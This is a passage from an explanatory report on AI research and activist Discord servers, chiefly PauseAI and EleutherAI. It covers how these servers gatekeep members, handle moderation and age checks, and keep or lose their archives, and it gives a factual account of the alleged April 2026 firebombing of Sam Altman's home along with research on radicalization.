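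A dispute over the February 2026 London march shows why outside accounts are useful. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organized the march with groups concerned about present-day harms, reported that people who had come because of those harms independently settled on the demand for a pause at a meeting afterward. An attendee disputed this, writing that the organizers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that people at the meeting had only listed their worries.

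The same critic complained that PauseAI's representative gave a speech without mentioning the risk of extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI's leadership team did speak about existential risk, so the critic may have been describing only one of several speeches. Other speakers had different priorities. Rachael Kent, for example, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. A broad coalition brings more people to protests but makes it harder to tell politicians what they all want. One director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

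Readers of the 2026 funding appeal made several other objections:

- **Location.** The United States and China matter most to a treaty, but PauseAI has no chapter in China and leaves America to PauseAI US. One reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones. Australian volunteers replied that their country has ties to both powers, and that countries outside the race can propose terms without appearing to surrender.
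- **Reputation.** The Future of Life Institute got far more support for a statement against superintelligence than PauseAI got for a similar one. The reader who pointed this out thought people might agree with a pause but not want to associate with PauseAI. PauseAI answered that signing a statement is a shallower commitment than joining a local group.
- **Capture.** More experienced political operators might take over the public anger that PauseAI organizes, for example to win rules that protect the biggest AI companies from competitors. PauseAI thinks it can prevent this by keeping its demand clear and dividing power between its central team and its local groups, but accepts that the danger is real.
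- **Access.** A few people with contacts in the White House may have more influence than a mass movement. PauseAI conceded that governments sometimes act on AI without public pressure. It argued that a policy made by one leader is easy for the next to reverse.

The last reply is the most persuasive, but it concerns how long a policy survives, and PauseAI has not yet helped pass one that could be tested. Vael Gates, a former grassroots organizer, made a more favorable case in the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 2026), arguing that such groups might be the most underfunded part of AI safety given how urgent their work is. But most of the groups in the roundup wrote their own entries, and nobody had independently verified them.

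PauseAI's three years of protests, conferences and lobbying have cost less than some companies pay one senior AI researcher, so even a modest influence on policy could justify the money. The evidence shows that volunteers recruited partly through Discord can reach politicians and attract press coverage, but there is much weaker evidence that they have changed a decision.

### Do people move from research servers to activist ones?

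Nobody has published a count of people who belong to both research and activist servers, but some individuals connect the two. Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI, spoke at PauseAI's first conference, and Rob Miles, whose Discord server produced AISafety.info, was on a panel there. The software developer who quit his job joined PauseAI's server after watching Leahy's talk, although he had learned about AI risk from podcasts and did not mention a research server.

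PauseAI also attracts people from the industry. Fournes worked in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, for about ten years before he joined. PauseAI says in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that many of its staff and volunteers are computer engineers and machine-learning specialists who left the industry because of the risks. This is evidence that people move from AI work to activism, but they could have come across the arguments at work, on LessWrong or in the news rather than on Discord. Some researchers prefer to stay out of campaigning. One who replied to the funding appeal was glad that PauseAI existed but wanted to stick to technical safety work.

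PauseAI could roughly estimate which other AI servers its applicants use by asking them on its sign-up form. With 200 applications a month, it would have a useful sample within a few weeks.

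## Who can join, who may speak and who is removed?

Anyone can join PauseAI's Discord server through its public invitation link, without filling in the volunteer form. A server that lets anyone join may still restrict what they can read, whether they can post, or whether they have any say in what the group does. Gatekeeping means the settings, rules and customs that control joining, reading, posting and having a say.

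| Gate | Discord settings | Customs that do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | Invitations, bans, screening bots | Sharing the link only with people a member knows |
| Reading | Roles, private channels, age-restricted channels | Moving sensitive conversations to another app |
| Speaking | Verification levels, read-only channels, word filters | Asking beginners to observe |
| Taking part in decisions | Private channels for administrators | Leaving decisions to staff, team leaders or whoever does the work |

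### What the settings can do

A ban from one Discord server doesn't apply to other servers, and the banned person can try to return with a new account. Some owners therefore install a screening bot. One such bot, Double Counter, looks for newcomers who already have another account or who hide their IP address. The company advertises that more than 600,000 communities use it. A critic writes on their website, lina.sh, that newcomers must open a link that records their IP address and browser details to pass the check. The critic thinks this exposes everyone's data to stop very few people.

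In October 2026, attackers broke into the systems of Double Counter, a Discord bot. Kicevski (2026) reported in *Double Counter Breach Exposes Data Tied to 28 Million Discord Accounts* that the attackers copied IP addresses and rough locations for 27 million accounts, and email addresses for 1 million. They also took over the bot and used it to advertise their own Discord server on about 50 large servers. Neither EleutherAI nor PauseAI is known to use Double Counter.

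Discord servers can use roles to control which channels members can read. On the server of CryptoHack, a site that teaches cryptography through puzzles, newcomers must answer a trivia question correctly before a bot gives them a role that reveals the other channels. The organizers added the question after a wave of spam and were sure it would work, but another wave arrived months later, so restricting access to channels may not protect members from spam. The organizers first suspected that the spammers were using software to copy the member list from an ordinary account.

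Owners can also mark a channel as age-restricted, which keeps out anyone Discord has not identified as an adult. They must do this for sexual content, but Discord co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy acknowledged in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that many communities also did it for politics and other heavy subjects. An activist server that did the same would shut out any adults Discord had not yet identified as adults. Vishnevskiy promised a separate label for channels on these subjects.

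Verification levels control who can post. At the medium level, Discord requires an email address that the member verified more than five minutes ago. The high level adds a ten-minute wait after joining the server, and the highest adds a verified phone number. The waits slow down a spammer with hundreds of new accounts, but they barely inconvenience one determined person. *Update Verification Level Help Text*, a user's post on Discord's support site, points out that members with an assigned role are exempt from the requirements. A server that gives everyone a role on arrival could therefore exempt all its new members.

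Moderators can also set Discord's AutoMod tool to block messages that contain certain words. On a server where people discuss human extinction every day, a filter that catches threats to kill someone will also catch ordinary arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. Discord's separate filters for sensitive media don't catch written threats because, according to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, they check images and videos but not text.

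Server settings have the least effect on how decisions are made. EleutherAI had no formal membership in 2022, as Phang and colleagues explained, so it had no list of people entitled to vote. The people who granted time on the group's shared computers had more power than any moderator. PauseAI's *Organization* lists an anonymous feedback form that members can use to object to a decision, but the form doesn't give them a vote.

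### Where research groups closed the gate

In 2022, BigScience's Slack was invitation-only, while LAION let anyone join its public Discord server but restricted what they could read. According to Phang and colleagues, LAION made heavy use of private threads there and kept research on a second, private server until the work was ready for the public.

Working in private gave LAION's researchers time to correct mistakes and made it harder for rivals to take their ideas. But visitors to the public server could not tell how much they were missing. A newcomer might have concluded that little was happening, or offered to do work that a private team had already finished.

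EleutherAI asks learners to mainly observe, explaining that its community is for researchers and "research-level discussion". This is a custom, and beginners can still post. The request saves moderators from having to test people's knowledge or check their credentials.

The custom's weakness is that people have to judge for themselves whether to post, so a cautious student with a good question may stay silent while an overconfident one posts anyway. EleutherAI also makes little distinction on the server between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators. This helps outsiders who already have something to contribute, but beginners may find it hard to tell whose advice to trust.

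### How PauseAI handles complaints

PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* applies to all the group's events and online spaces. It prohibits threats, stalking, unwanted sexual attention, name-calling, publishing someone's private information, and demeaning people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. An awkward remark is not automatically a violation, but repeating it after somebody has objected is, and so is arguing with the person who objected. The code does not forbid doubting that a pause is a good idea, but PauseAI asks members to criticize ideas rather than people.

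Volunteer moderators watch the Discord server from day to day. Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, they must pass serious concerns to a Designated Safeguarding Contact, whose Discord name should be pinned in a visible channel. Members who report a problem on Discord should be told to email this person instead. The contact decides how urgent the matter is, whether to call the police or child protection services, and what PauseAI should do. The possible responses are:

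1. an informal conversation or reminder
2. a formal warning
3. an agreement or conditions about future behavior
4. removal from an event
5. temporary suspension from PauseAI's spaces
6. a permanent ban from all of them
7. referral to the authorities

The contact can match the response to the severity of the case, so a reminder need not be the first response to a serious threat. While looking into a complaint, the contact can also suspend someone or restrict their access to channels without finding them at fault.

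A permanent ban from PauseAI is hard to enforce because some local groups use WhatsApp or their own Discord servers, and each needs to know whom to keep out. The protocol limits information about a case to people who need it, so the contact has to decide how much to tell a local organizer, who may be running a group chat in another country.

PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* requires the contact to acknowledge a formal complaint within three working days, speak to both sides and any witnesses, and give the accused person a summary of the allegations and a chance to respond. PauseAI can keep investigating after the complainant withdraws if it thinks other members are at risk. It promises to keep reports confidential, meaning few people will see them, but it can't always promise anonymity because the details may reveal who complained.

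Under these rules, the same contact receives the complaint, investigates it and decides the outcome, sometimes with senior leaders. PauseAI says an independent route must always be available for complaints about the contact or those leaders, but all three documents list the outside adviser as "to be confirmed." The harassment policy also directs people who are unhappy with an outcome to this adviser. None of the documents describes how a banned member can appeal.

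### Members under 18

Discord accepts users from the age of 13, so an open activist server will probably attract some teenagers. PauseAI forbids adults to message or call a minor one-to-one unless a parent or guardian knows about it. Conversations with minors should take place in public channels where possible, and nobody may use disappearing messages. Minors need written consent from a parent or guardian to attend in-person events. PauseAI bans accounts used for predatory behavior toward minors and reports them to the platform and, where appropriate, the authorities.

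Moderators can't use Discord to check which members these rules protect. Discord now sorts accounts into age groups but does not show a member's group to anyone else on a server. This protects teenagers from adults who might search for them, but a well-meaning volunteer can then break PauseAI's rule without knowing it. The risk is greatest when a new member joins, because PauseAI's onboarding team offers newcomers a private call. The volunteer would need to ask about age before offering one.

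### The platform's rules

Discord can remove an entire server or individual users whom its moderators would keep. Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025), in force since September 29 of that year, prohibit threats, including indirect and suggestive ones, and organizing or glorifying violence. Users may not publish people's personal information without consent, organize raids on other servers, or return under a new account after Discord permanently removes them. When enforcing some rules, Discord also considers what a person did elsewhere.

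Most of PauseAI's work fits easily within Discord's rules, but a more radical group would have to be careful. Discord requires users to obey the law, so it would have grounds to act against a server where people planned an illegal blockade, even a peaceful one. Posting an executive's home address could also break the rule on personal information, whatever the members meant to do with it.

Owners of servers open to everyone have extra duties, and Discord expects their moderators to deal with reports and know when to pass them to the company's safety staff. But in October 2023, Discord staff working out how to hold servers responsible for bad behavior found that they had no consistent definition of an active moderator. Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* reported that some people received moderator powers automatically on joining a server and never posted, and that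 others had quarreled with the owner and deliberately broke Discord's rules to get the server shut down. A volunteer group that hands out moderator roles freely risks both problems.

Discord had just introduced milder penalties for individuals. Someone who flooded another server with messages might temporarily lose the ability to send them, and repeated violations would usually lead to a one-year ban rather than a permanent one, though violent extremism remained an exception. Discord had tested the system on a small group of servers, but Platformer gave no figures on whether people behaved better afterward.

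### Age checks and leaked identity documents

In 2025 Discord began asking users in the United Kingdom and Australia to confirm they were adults before seeing age-restricted material. That autumn, it disclosed that hackers had obtained data from its customer-support system. In *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), Discord estimated that the hackers might have seen photos of government identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age.

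The size of the leak and who was responsible are disputed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA, but Stahie (2025) reported in *Discord Data Breach* that 5CA denied anyone had hacked its systems.

Discord (2026) announced on February 9 that it would give every user teenagers' settings from March, and that adults could change them after an age check. Many users thought they would need a face scan or an identity document to keep using Discord. Later that month, the company postponed the change and admitted that it had explained the plan badly. It also said it had tested the identity-checking company Persona in Britain and rejected it because Persona did not keep face scans on the user's phone.

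Under a revised system that started in late September, Discord estimates most users' ages from signals such as how old their account is and what kinds of servers they have joined. It says it doesn't read messages for this purpose, that no single server determines the result, and that more than 90 percent of users won't have to do anything. New accounts remain unconfirmed until Discord has enough information about them.

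Members who haven't confirmed their age can still use most of an AI server. In Britain, where Discord doesn't use its automatic age estimate, they can join and post in any ordinary channel. But they can't enter age-restricted channels or speak in Stage channels, where a few people address an audience. A British volunteer who refused an age check could listen to a talk there but not give one.

Governments may force Discord to tighten these checks. Brazil is suing the company for 500 million reais, about $97 million, over user protections (Claims Journal, *Brazil Seeks $97 Million From App Discord Over User Protections*, 2026). Florida's attorney general also sued in October over Discord's child-safety claims and age verification (McConvey, *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*, 2026).

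### What a pseudonym still protects

People on AI servers often use pseudonyms. An employee of an AI company, for instance, might not want colleagues to know that they post on PauseAI's server. A pseudonym hides a member's name from other members, but each verification check can give Discord or another company more information about that member.

| Check | What the member provides | What it opens |
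|---|---|---|
| Email | An address | Posting on servers that require one |
| Phone | A mobile number that no other Discord account uses | Posting on servers at the highest verification level |
| Automatic age estimate | Nothing new | Age-restricted channels, if Discord concludes that the member is an adult |
| Age confirmation | For example, a credit card, an age range from Apple or Google, a video selfie or an identity document | Age-restricted channels |
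| Screening bot | An internet address and browser details | Whatever the server's owner puts behind the check |

The phone check probably affects pseudonymous members most, including cautious whistleblowers. Discord's *Verification Required FAQ* rules out landlines, internet phone numbers and burner numbers, so most people will have to use their everyday mobile number. The same requirement makes it harder for a banned harasser to return, because they need another working number.

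Discord says that age checks don't connect a person's identity to their account, that video selfies stay on the user's device, and that its contractors delete identity documents after checking the user's age. These assurances cover the normal process, but the 2025 leak came from appeals, in which a person had to examine the document. The stolen support records could include a real name, email address and Discord username, which together might reveal who owns an account. Discord said the hackers saw no messages except those to its support and safety teams.

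Pseudonymous members are safest if they avoid age-restricted channels and never send Discord an identity document. Server owners can help by not putting ordinary political discussion behind an age check, and by requiring a phone number only when spam or harassment makes it necessary.

### How strict should the gates be?

The main argument for strict entry rules on research servers is that beginners may drive experts away. On activist servers, the concern is that a journalist or opponent can join and quote any member as a spokesperson for the movement. Both kinds of server also need to protect members from harassment. After the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, an activist group could hardly ignore the risk of violence.

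Restricting who can join is a poor way to meet most of these needs. A quiz or a ten-minute wait can't reveal that someone plans to hurt people. A campaign can control its message by deciding who talks to the press, while leaving ordinary members free to chat. PauseAI takes a similar approach to protests. It can't check everyone's beliefs, but it asks protesters to commit to nonviolence under its *Protesters Code of Conduct*.

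Strict entry rules also turn away people the group would want later. Eric Hallahan and Shivanshu Purohit began as spectators, and at that stage they needed to be able to read more than they needed to be able to speak. A server that lets everyone read but asks beginners to hold back from posting can therefore protect its experts' time while still letting spectators find their way into research.

Moderators can become unaccountable even when their rules are reasonable. Sentient Futures' *Moderation Banning Policy* lets members present their case while moderators review it, but a member who keeps challenging the decision afterward may receive a final warning and then a suspension or ban. This prevents endless arguments, which can exhaust volunteers. It also lets moderators punish a member for continuing to say the moderators were wrong, so the policy needs an appeal to someone who was not involved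 in the decision. PauseAI has a similar gap because its outside adviser is unnamed.

Over time, a server may keep mainly the people who agree with its leaders, even if it never bans critics, because critics can get tired of arguing and leave. PauseAI's anonymous feedback form lets leaders hear objections, but other members can't see or discuss them. The public replies to its 2026 funding appeal were more useful in this respect, because supporters and critics could answer one another and PauseAI had to respond publicly.

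## What did the attack on Sam Altman's home show about open activist servers?

Daniel Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's Discord server, which is open to anyone, around April 2024. Two years later, prosecutors accused him of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The server's moderators had warned him once, over a message that did not mention violence. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include attempted murder. Police and prosecutors are the main public sources on the attack, while information about his time on the server comes mainly from PauseAI, which had a reputation to protect.

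### The attack and the court case

Moreno-Gama, 20, lived in the Houston suburb of Spring, Texas. He checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, 2026, spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in northern California, and returned to the hotel the next day. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* report for these movements. The authorities have not explained the trip to Redding.

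*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) contains the FBI's sworn account of what happened next. At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owned, and it set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Nobody was hurt at either place.

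The document is the main evidence of a motive. Its first part, "Your Last Warning", carried Moreno-Gama's name and stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part discussed human extinction, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

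| Date in 2026 | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| April 13 | Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that covers firebombs |
| April 14 | At his first hearing in state court, a judge kept him in custody |
| May 5 | He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and a judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation |
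| July 8 | A judge set his preliminary hearing in the state case for August 19 |

The state case is more serious than the federal one. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* lists eight charges, including two of attempted murder. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026), the district attorney alleges that the suspect tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, and said the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal explosives charge carries 5 to 20 years, and the firearm charge up to 10.

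His public defender, Diamond Ward, disputes the attempted murder charges and called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also told the Associated Press (2026) that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the document.

In mid-2026, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama, because they thought he might have had help. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper had also found a gun in a room registered to him. The US attorney's office had not decided whether to treat the attack as terrorism. In the office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company And Its CEO* (2026), the federal prosecutor Craig Missakian promised to do so if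 the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news reports left out this condition.

The court heard on July 8 that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment and may avoid a conviction. Ward said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, and that she was not seeking diversion for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). As of that hearing, no court had ruled on his guilt.

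### What he wrote, and what the moderators did

Within two days of the attack, reporters had connected Moreno-Gama to PauseAI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirmed that he had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It added that he had held no role, taken part in no campaigns and attended no events.

Whether he was a "member" depends on the definition. Discord would have counted him as one because his account had joined the server, but Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both denied he had ever belonged. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American group, said he "didn't get any further in onboarding". Some online commentators still called him a PauseAI activist.

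On Discord he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", according to the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The name refers to the war humans wage against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On December 3, 2025, he wrote on PauseAI's server: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026), a moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI gave a milder account, saying that none of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, and that moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him "out of caution".

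The warning was a sensible response to what the moderator could see. On a campaign's server, "time to act" normally means that people should write to a politician or come to a protest, and banning everyone who wrote such things would soon remove most of the activists. But warning someone about the limit doesn't show the moderator why he came near it. PauseAI's statement doesn't mention any private conversation with him after the warning.

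He left clearer signs in Stop AI's public online forum. According to Stop AI, he joined several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum. The question could have come from somebody who wanted to debate the ethics of sabotage, or from somebody looking for accomplices. The answer enforced the group's rule, but it also ended the only conversation in which anyone might have learned why he was asking.

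Between January and March 2026, he published six long posts on the newsletter site Substack. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he praised two figures he called the Warrior and the Martyr, described the Warrior as willing to kill for his ideas, and asked readers to follow their spirit. He ended by hoping to see them again "in a different life". The post is far more alarming than the December message, and a moderator would not have seen it even by reading everything on PauseAI's server.

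Someone who had seen the forum question, the December message and the Substack post together would have had good reason to worry, but no server setting brings such things together. Moderators of separate groups would have to tell one another about people who worried them. They would need to be careful, because a shared list of suspects could also be used to blacklist members for being difficult.

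PauseAI banned the suspect after news of the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone. Deletion makes sense for spam or harassment because it hides the material from other members, but in a criminal investigation, a suspect's messages may be evidence of what he intended and whom he talked to. PauseAI stopped the moderator once it recognized this, but did not say how many messages the moderator had already deleted.

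Stopping the deletions was also in PauseAI's interest, because deleting the suspect's messages in the hours after an arrest would have looked like a cover-up. PauseAI claims he never explicitly called for violence, and investigators can check that only against the messages themselves. Moderators could avoid the problem by saving a copy of a banned member's messages before removing them.

Discord itself announced on April 13 that it had banned him for "off-platform behavior", as Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*. The ban covered the whole platform, but he was already in jail, so it had little practical effect.

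### Could moderators have picked him out?

PauseAI reported about 100 messages a day on its server in 2024. At that rate, members would post about 73,000 messages in two years, and his 34 would be about one in 2,100. A moderator who read everything would have seen one of his messages roughly once every three weeks. This is only an illustration, because the daily number may have changed after 2024.

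He wouldn't have stood out by posting a lot, either. PauseAI counted more than 1,500 people on the server at around the same time. If 1,500 people wrote 73,000 messages, the average would be 49 each, somewhat more than he wrote. (The average hides a great deal, since a few people usually write most of the messages on any server.)

The one in 2,100 figure describes messages, not the chance that a member is dangerous. Suppose that one of a server's 1,500 members will commit an attack, and that moderators have a test that always identifies an attacker and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag the attacker and about 15 harmless people, so a flagged member would have a one in 16 chance of being the attacker. If the test wrongly flagged 10 percent, the chance would fall to about one in 150.

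This is the base-rate problem. When something is very rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. No moderator has a test nearly this accurate, and most servers of this size will probably never have an attacker as a member, in which case every alarm is false. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gives some sign on the server, as Moreno-Gama apparently did in his 34 messages.

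How moderators should respond to a suspicion therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sending all 16 people a friendly private message takes an afternoon, and most of them might welcome it. Banning all 16 would remove 15 harmless members and might push the dangerous one somewhere nobody is watching. Reporting all 16 to the police would be worse. But harmless people rarely name a target and a time, so a moderator who sees a threat that specific has good reason to call the police at once.

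### Sam Kirchner was no stranger

The other case in the public record involves someone at the center of a group. In November 2025, about five months before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers, whom Goldman did not identify, had told police that Sam Kirchner, the 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people".

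Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and he was still missing in mid-April 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt at OpenAI. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent and that it removed Kirchner in 2025.

| | Daniel Moreno-Gama | Sam Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
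| Place in the movement | Posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server; no role | Co-founded Stop AI; earlier involved in PauseAI |
| Known warning signs | A message, a question on a forum, Substack posts | An alleged assault, reported talk of abandoning nonviolence, reported threats |
| Who saw them | Moderators and readers online | People who worked with him, and callers to the police |
| Outcome | Accused of a firebombing; awaiting trial | OpenAI staff sheltered; he disappeared |

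An entry quiz, a waiting period or a vetting call would not have stopped Kirchner, because he had started the group himself. The protection came from people who were close enough to notice and willing to report him. PauseAI knew Moreno-Gama only as an account on its server, so it had no such people around him.

The two cases also call for different rules. Moderators can handle a stranger's odd message. But when a founder starts to talk about violence, the people he would have to answer to may be his friends or work under him, so a group needs to decide in advance who can suspend a leader and who will call the police.

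### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. Altman first connected the attack to a critical *New Yorker* profile of him, published days earlier, which he called "incendiary". He later took the word back. The profile probably did not give Moreno-Gama the idea, because he had written about killing for one's beliefs by March, but it could have affected his timing.

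Weiss-Blatt, who has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years, told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence." She singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for insisting that extinction is imminent. She also pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence.

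The evidence partly fits her account. The stated subject of Moreno-Gama's document was extinction, and his December message used the image of midnight, as the film's title does. But the image is common, and there is no evidence that he had seen the film. If Ward is right about his psychosis, illness may explain why he acted, while the arguments about AI explain his choice of target. A court may have to decide how much weight to give each.

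Research on terrorism supports her claim about motives better than her claim that such attacks should surprise nobody. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinions and radical action need separate explanations, because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them. Thousands of people on AI servers have heard that AI may kill everyone, and almost none have been accused of violence, so the message alone can't explain who attacks. It may still raise the risk slightly across a very large audience, but such a small increase would be hard to detect.

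No study of radicalization can establish whether the warnings are true. If advanced AI could cause human extinction, people have to be able to say so, even though it will frighten some listeners. If the danger is exaggerated, as Weiss-Blatt believes, there is no such justification for frightening them. Either way, campaigners can choose between calling named executives murderers and explaining what listeners can lawfully do.

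PauseAI argued that organized groups make violence less likely. It said that people who are afraid look for ways to act, and that without a peaceful movement they would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone," with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, also told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do."

Moreno-Gama had access to that peaceful alternative for two years and, by PauseAI's account, never used it. His case therefore shows only that being on the server wasn't enough. Nobody can know whether he would have behaved differently if somebody had drawn him into a local group. Kirchner's case is harder to square with PauseAI's argument, because he had colleagues, protests to organize and a commitment to nonviolence, and if the callers were right, he still threatened to kill people.

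A 2014 study of 119 lone terrorists, *Bombing Alone* by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, gives the argument some support. In most cases, the person had told family or friends about his or her intentions. So someone with friends in a peaceful group would have more people who might hear of a plan and try to stop it. A server where members know one another only by pseudonym offers much less of this protection.

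Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that campaigns for regulation or a pause are clearly distinct from groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaigns, and recommended engaging with them. He gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century. They objected to how employers were introducing machines, he said, and turned to violence after nobody listened.

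Lubrano's distinction holds for the organizations. PauseAI forbids violence and lobbies for a treaty, while Moreno-Gama's document urged people to kill. The distinction is less useful for judging individuals, because someone can join a peaceful group's server while holding views the group rejects. The Luddite example also suggests that governments bear some responsibility, since frightened people may lose faith in lawful campaigning if they see it fail.

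Research also gives reasons to consider online talk alongside offline activity. Gill and several colleagues later studied 223 people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom and found no clear division between online and offline radicalization, since plotters were often active in both. The published evidence about Moreno-Gama mostly concerns his online activity because that is what reporters could examine. Investigators may know much more about the people he met, including whoever phoned the hotel.

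### What the groups changed

In its statement, PauseAI promised to keep moderating its spaces and keep its standards clear, but it announced no new rules for the server. It said that no organization can predict or control everyone who joins a public server. Elmore said that volunteers already went through vetting, which controls who can represent the campaign but not who can post on an open server. Discord's guidelines already allowed it to consider what users did elsewhere, so it did not need a new rule.

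## How much of what happens on Discord can outsiders find, and how long does it last?

Anyone can join EleutherAI's Discord server and read its discussions, so EleutherAI calls them public. Members can search most of what people have written there since 2020. Search engines find almost none of it, and critics call Discord a closed box because so little of its content appears on the web. Members can lose years of messages when somebody deletes a server, though copies that outsiders made may stay online indefinitely.

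### What members can search and outsiders can't

While working on the GPT-Neo models, Leo Gao ran into a crash and posted on EleutherAI's server that loading one piece of software before the others fixed it. Sid Black warned that two commands with nearly the same name did different things. Programmers look up notes like these every day, but search engines could not find them while they were only on Discord. They are on the web now because EleutherAI copied them into its 2021 anniversary post, mostly as jokes about how miserable the work had been.

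People outside AI have the same trouble. A commenter on *One of Reddit’s biggest communities is suggesting users move to Discord*, whose device ran software from a group that communicated mainly through Discord, said fixes were nearly impossible to find there. Another wanted a way to copy Discord to the web so people could search it.

Joining a server helps only people who already suspect that the answer is there, and they also have to guess its wording. Gao announced the crash in one line and gave the solution a few lines later without naming the model again, so someone searching for "neo" would find the crash but have to scroll down for the solution.

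Outsiders who browse Discord's directory mainly learn a server's name, description and size. For example, Discord has listed Mistral AI's server with 36,961 members and Unsloth AI's, whose owner makes software for fine-tuning models, with 36,816. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can also look through the open channels of servers in the directory before joining. The public web pages that Discord introduced in November 2026 won't show messages from the years when EleutherAI built its models.

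| Where the words are | Who can find them | If the author deletes the message | If the server closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord channel | Members with access to the channel | Members lose it | Members lose it |
| Blog post that quotes the chat | Anyone with a search engine | The quotation stays | The quotation stays |
| Machine-written digest | Anyone who visits the digest's website | The summary stays | The summary stays |
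| Research dataset | Anyone with a copy | It stays if the researchers had already copied it | It stays |

Information on the open web can also go unnoticed. In late 2021, EleutherAI left live charts of GPT-NeoX-20B's training on a public page without telling anyone, to see who was watching. As far as members could tell, the first person to find them was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom other users ignored. More than a week passed before others on 4chan rediscovered the charts and people began asking about the model.

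### How conversations disappear

When the group chose the name EleutherAI in 2020, Connor Leahy told members that he would soon delete a channel they no longer needed, and that they should copy anything they wanted to keep. The anniversary post reproduces his announcement, but the channel's name appears as "#deleted-channel", which Discord displays when a link points to a channel that no longer exists. If members had discussed the new name there, anyone looking for the rejected suggestions would need a copy made that week.

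A whole server can disappear in the same way. The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where people discuss running AI models on their own computers, had more than 500,000 members when its moderators opened a new Discord server. According to Tokenfeed's summary of their announcement, a former moderator had deleted the previous official server. The summary doesn't include the moderator's reason or how much was lost.

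Only the owner can delete a Discord server, so the former moderator presumably owned it or controlled the owner's account. The other moderators and the people who had written the messages could do nothing about it. The Reddit forum kept going. Its moderators wanted the new server partly for quick technical questions, which get buried on Reddit, and another deletion would erase the answers. The group could reduce this risk by giving ownership to someone accountable to the other moderators and copying the best answers to Reddit.

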